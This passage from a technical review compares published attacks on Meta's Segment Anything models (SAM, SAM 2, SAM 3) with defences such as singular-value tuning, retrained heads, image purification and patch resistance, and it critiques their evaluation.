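An attack counted as successful only if the IoU with SAM's clean mask fell below 0.5 for both the click and the box. On SA-1B, with 20 steps, the cross-prompt attack succeeded on 75.6% of images at a budget of 16/255, but only 36.2% at 8/255. Attacks on boxes alone succeeded on 44.5% of images at 16/255, and attacks on clicks alone on 3.3%. SAM 2 was harder to attack, with success rates between 33% and 37% at 16/255 on three datasets. In *Universal Concept Disruption*, a universal version moderately lowered SAM 3's mask AP, from 59.43 to 47.54.

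For the defence, Long and colleagues changed only the convolutional layers at the end of the image encoder. Singular value decomposition splits such a layer's weight matrix $W$ into separate directions:

$$W = \sum_i p_i\, u_i v_i^{T}$$

The layer measures how far its input points in direction $v_i$, multiplies the result by the singular value $p_i$, and outputs it in direction $u_i$. The defence trains only the 512 singular values, compared with about 94 million weights in the model.

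Suppose a perturbation shifts the input by 4 along a direction with a singular value of 2, so the output shifts by 8. Reducing the singular value to 0.5 cuts the output shift to 2, but it also cuts the clean image's signal in that direction to a quarter of its original size. An attacker who knows the new singular values can look for a perturbation that uses other directions.

The hardened version of SAM was trained for 500 passes on attacked images from Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday objects. The table shows the mIoU against the annotations, in percent, first for the original SAM and then for the hardened version.

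| Dataset | Clean, click | Clean, box | Click attack | Box attack | Cross-prompt attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 53.5 → 71.3 | 87.1 → 80.9 | 29.5 → 50.8 | 16.9 → 39.5 | 6.4 → 35.0 |
| COCO | 38.1 → 54.8 | 78.8 → 64.2 | 26.9 → 47.1 | 11.7 → 37.2 | 5.9 → 29.6 |
| SA-1B | 32.0 → 28.7 | 94.0 → 74.0 | 23.7 → 52.2 | 17.2 → 41.5 | 8.1 → 36.0 |

The hardened model gains between 20 and 29 percentage points under attack, but its accuracy is still far below what it reaches on clean images with box prompts. The gains carry over to COCO and SA-1B, which it wasn't trained on. The loss of accuracy on clean images also carries over, and with box prompts it is larger on SA-1B (20 points) than on VOC (6 points).

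The improvement on clean images with clicks probably has little to do with attacks. VOC's annotations outline whole objects, so training on them may teach SAM to outline the whole man when a user clicks on his shirt. The same change could account for some of the gain under attack. Training the same 512 numbers on unaltered VOC images and then attacking the resulting model could separate the two effects, but the main experiments don't include this control.

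The SA-1B results are also odd because the hardened model scores 52.2% under the click attack but only 28.7% with clicks on clean images. Long and colleagues don't say which prompts they used for the attacked scores. If they used clicks, the attack made the hardened model more accurate. This could happen because their training loss uses only attacked images, so the model may have adapted to the perturbation itself.

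Adapting more weights did not make SAM more resistant. Under the cross-prompt attack on VOC, LoRA, which trained 144,000 parameters, reached an mIoU of 27.0%, while a version that retrained nearly all of SAM reached 8.7%. On clean SA-1B images with box prompts, the retrained version's mIoU fell from 94.0% to 8.6%. Long and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The result shows that full retraining on a small dataset can fail badly, but not what full adversarial training on SA-1B would achieve.

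The weakest part of the evidence is the choice of attacks. Long and colleagues scored the hardened model on what they call "adversarial datasets", and they describe no attack recomputed on that model. If the perturbations were computed on SAM before hardening, the test measures how well old attacks transfer to a slightly changed model. An adaptive attack, computed on the new weights, could be much stronger. They also tested no patches and hardened only the original SAM.

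### When is the loss of clean accuracy worth it?

Suppose a defence costs $C$ points on clean images and gains $R$ points on attacked ones. If a share $a$ of all images is attacked, the defence raises average accuracy only when

$$aR > (1-a)\,C, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad a > \frac{C}{C+R}$$

The box results on clean images and under the cross-prompt attack put the threshold at about 18% of images on VOC, 38% on COCO and 42% on SA-1B. These figures are rough because the attacked scores may involve other prompts. Few photo editors will see that large a share of attacked images. Where one wrong mask could cause an accident, though, average accuracy isn't the right measure, and an operator may accept a lower average.

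### ASAM aims at accuracy

Li, Xiao and Tang (2024), in *ASAM*, also tuned SAM on adversarial images, but to help it segment ordinary pictures better rather than to defend it. They do not report testing the tuned model under attack.

The method creates its training images with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The generator first converts a photograph into a compact internal code. The method then changes this code so that the regenerated picture raises SAM's loss but still looks natural. Computing the gradient through every step of the generator would exceed the available memory, so the method replaces that part of the calculation with a constant. In some of the resulting pictures, the object blends into the background, which trains SAM on camouflaged objects.

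The *Supplementary Material for ASAM* compares three ways to tune SAM. The original SAM averages 73.2% over five datasets. Tuning only the output token, the learned vector from which the decoder computes a mask, raises this to 74.5%. Tuning the whole decoder lowers the original average to 69.9%, and tuning all of SAM lowers it to 67.5%. With the largest encoder, tuning the output token adds only 0.3 points.

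ASAM's encoder is identical to SAM's, so an attack on the encoder's features, such as Croce and Hein's, produces the same distorted embedding in both models. Any resistance would have to come from the one retrained vector in the decoder, which seems unlikely to help much, though nobody appears to have tested it.

### Defences for SAM 2 and SAM 3

Carion and colleagues at Meta report that SAM 3 is twice as accurate as existing systems at segmenting named concepts. Researchers outside Meta have done the work on attacks. Long and colleagues had already attacked SAM 2 by October 2025, so *Vanish into Thin Air* slightly overstated the case when it called the model's robustness unexplored that month. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a training method that makes SAM 2 more resistant to attack.

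For SAM 3, *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* tests three defences against its own universal perturbation at 8/255. One prompts the model with four phrasings of the same concept, for example "cat", "a photo of cat", "all cat" and "the visible cat", and keeps a detection only if its average score exceeds the threshold. Another retrains the detection head and the presence score on clean and attacked images, with the image and text encoders frozen. The training includes names of absent objects so that the model can't succeed just by raising every presence score. The table gives the mask AP.

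| Defence | Clean images | Original perturbation | Perturbation recomputed on the defended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.43 | 18.73 | not applicable |
| Four phrasings | 16.55 | 2.03 | not tested |
| Retrained head | 60.62 | 20.84 | 32.28 |

Using four phrasings reduces the drop caused by the attack from 41 points to 15, but only because the model already scores so low with this defence when it isn't under attack. Even under attack, a user would be better off without it.

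Retraining the head keeps the accuracy on clean images but adds only two points under attack. The adaptive attack lowered the score less than the old perturbation did, so its optimization must have stopped at a poor solution. An attacker who knows the defended model can still use the old perturbation, so the retrained model's AP under attack is at most 20.84. On cgF1, which also penalizes detecting absent objects, the retrained model scores slightly lower under the old perturbation than the undefended SAM 3 (17.21 against 20.49).

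The third defence is a filter for videos in which the attacker perturbs only the first frames. It keeps a track only if the track's recent scores have a high median and its mask overlaps enough with the previous one. With 14 attacked frames followed by one clean frame, the filter cuts the loss on the clean frame from 10.36 points to 1.11. But the score under attack is lower with the filter (37.21) than without it (43.58). Whether one, seven or 14 frames are attacked, the filter lowers the score by more than the attack does.

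Developers of specialised systems have also started to work on resistance. *ForensicsSAM* (2025) adapts SAM to find forged parts of images and includes protection against perturbations made using the public model. *Attack for Defense* (2025) deals with the choice of point prompts that mislead SAM and doesn't protect it from altered pixels.

### Cleaning the image first

A defender can process every image before it reaches the encoder. *Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality metrics* (2024) lists cropping, blurring, JPEG compression and networks that regenerate the image. Processing the images leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the same defense can be used with several models.

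JPEG compression converts blocks of the image into frequencies and rounds each frequency's strength to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. If the step is 10 and an attacker changes a strength from 2 to 3, rounding removes the change because both values become 0. But rounding can also enlarge a change. If the attacker changes 24 to 26, the values round to 20 and 30, so a difference of 2 becomes 10. On balance, compression tends to help because most fine detail in a photograph is weak and rounds to zero, along with the perturbation.

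Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, which weakens patterns that alternate quickly. Added noise partly overwrites the perturbation, according to *I2V-DETACH* (2026), a study of protecting images from video generators. A diffusion cleaner also adds noise, but then uses a generative model to remove it, which is meant to remove the perturbation as well. GridPure, a version for large images, cuts the image into a grid, repeats small cleaning steps on each piece and merges the results.

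All of these methods can remove detail that SAM needs to find edges. Strong JPEG compression alone left ViT-H with an mIoU of 0.679 on unattacked images, and the corruptions tried against AdvPCS lowered SAM 3's score on clean images by about 30 points without stopping the attack. *Universal Concept Disruption* leaves out image corruptions as defences because a large drop in performance on clean images makes it hard to tell whether a defence works.

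*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which concerns AI agents that read screens and web pages, sets out a fairer test. It compares each cleaner with alternatives that need little compute, matched by how much they reduce performance on clean images. For example, if a diffusion cleaner lowers the score on clean images by 5 points, it is compared with the strongest compression that lowers the score by no more than 5. A slow cleaner is worth running only if it beats compression in this comparison.

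The attack must also run through the cleaner. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so plain PGD gets no useful direction and the defence looks stronger than it is. The usual way round this is called BPDA. The attacker applies the real cleaner $g$ to the image but ignores it when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x))\big) \approx \nabla_z L\big(f(z)\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

This works when $g(x)$ is close to $x$, which must be true of any cleaner that preserves the picture. The protocol runs such an attack for 60 steps, continues to 180 to check that it has converged, and confirms that accuracy doesn't rise when the attacker gets a larger budget. A rise would mean the attack is failing for technical reasons, much as the recomputed attack on SAM 3's retrained head did. No study appears to have tested SAM with a cleaner in this way.

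### Why this training may not stop a patch

The tests of defences on SAM and SAM 3 all used faint perturbations. A patch is limited in area, while a faint perturbation is limited in how much it changes each pixel, so the two attacks allow different sets of images. For example, a black square pasted onto a white wall is a valid patch but far exceeds a budget of 8/255, so adversarial training with that budget never includes such an image.

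Let $G$ be the sum of the absolute gradients of the loss over all colour values, and $s$ the share of $G$ that lies under the patch. With values from 0 to 1, a linear estimate is that a faint perturbation of 8/255 can raise the loss by about $0.031\,G$. A patch can move each value it covers all the way to 0 or 1, a change of about 0.5 on average, so by the same estimate it can raise the loss by about $0.5\,s\,G$. The patch is therefore the stronger attack once $s$ exceeds about 6%.

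Suppose that training cuts $G$ to a tenth, but the share under the patch rises from 5% to 60%. The faint attack becomes ten times weaker, while the patch's effect rises from $0.025\,G$ to $0.030\,G$, where $G$ is the value before training. Nothing in the training prevents this, although it could also happen to reduce sensitivity everywhere and so help against patches. The estimate is also unreliable for changes as large as a patch makes, which is another reason to run the test instead of relying on the argument.

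There seems to be no published measurement of how well a segmentation model hardened against faint perturbations resists patches. One could optimize a patch on the hardened model's weights and compare its effect with that of a patch of the same size and position on the original model. Robust SAM would be a convenient hardened model to use.

Researchers have instead treated patches as a separate problem, either masking them, as described earlier, or changing the model. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) modifies the attention mechanism of models with fixed classes. The paper measures robustness by how little the attacked result matches the attacker's chosen target. A defence can therefore score well even when the patch ruins the segmentation, so the scores can't be compared with the mIoU results for SAM.
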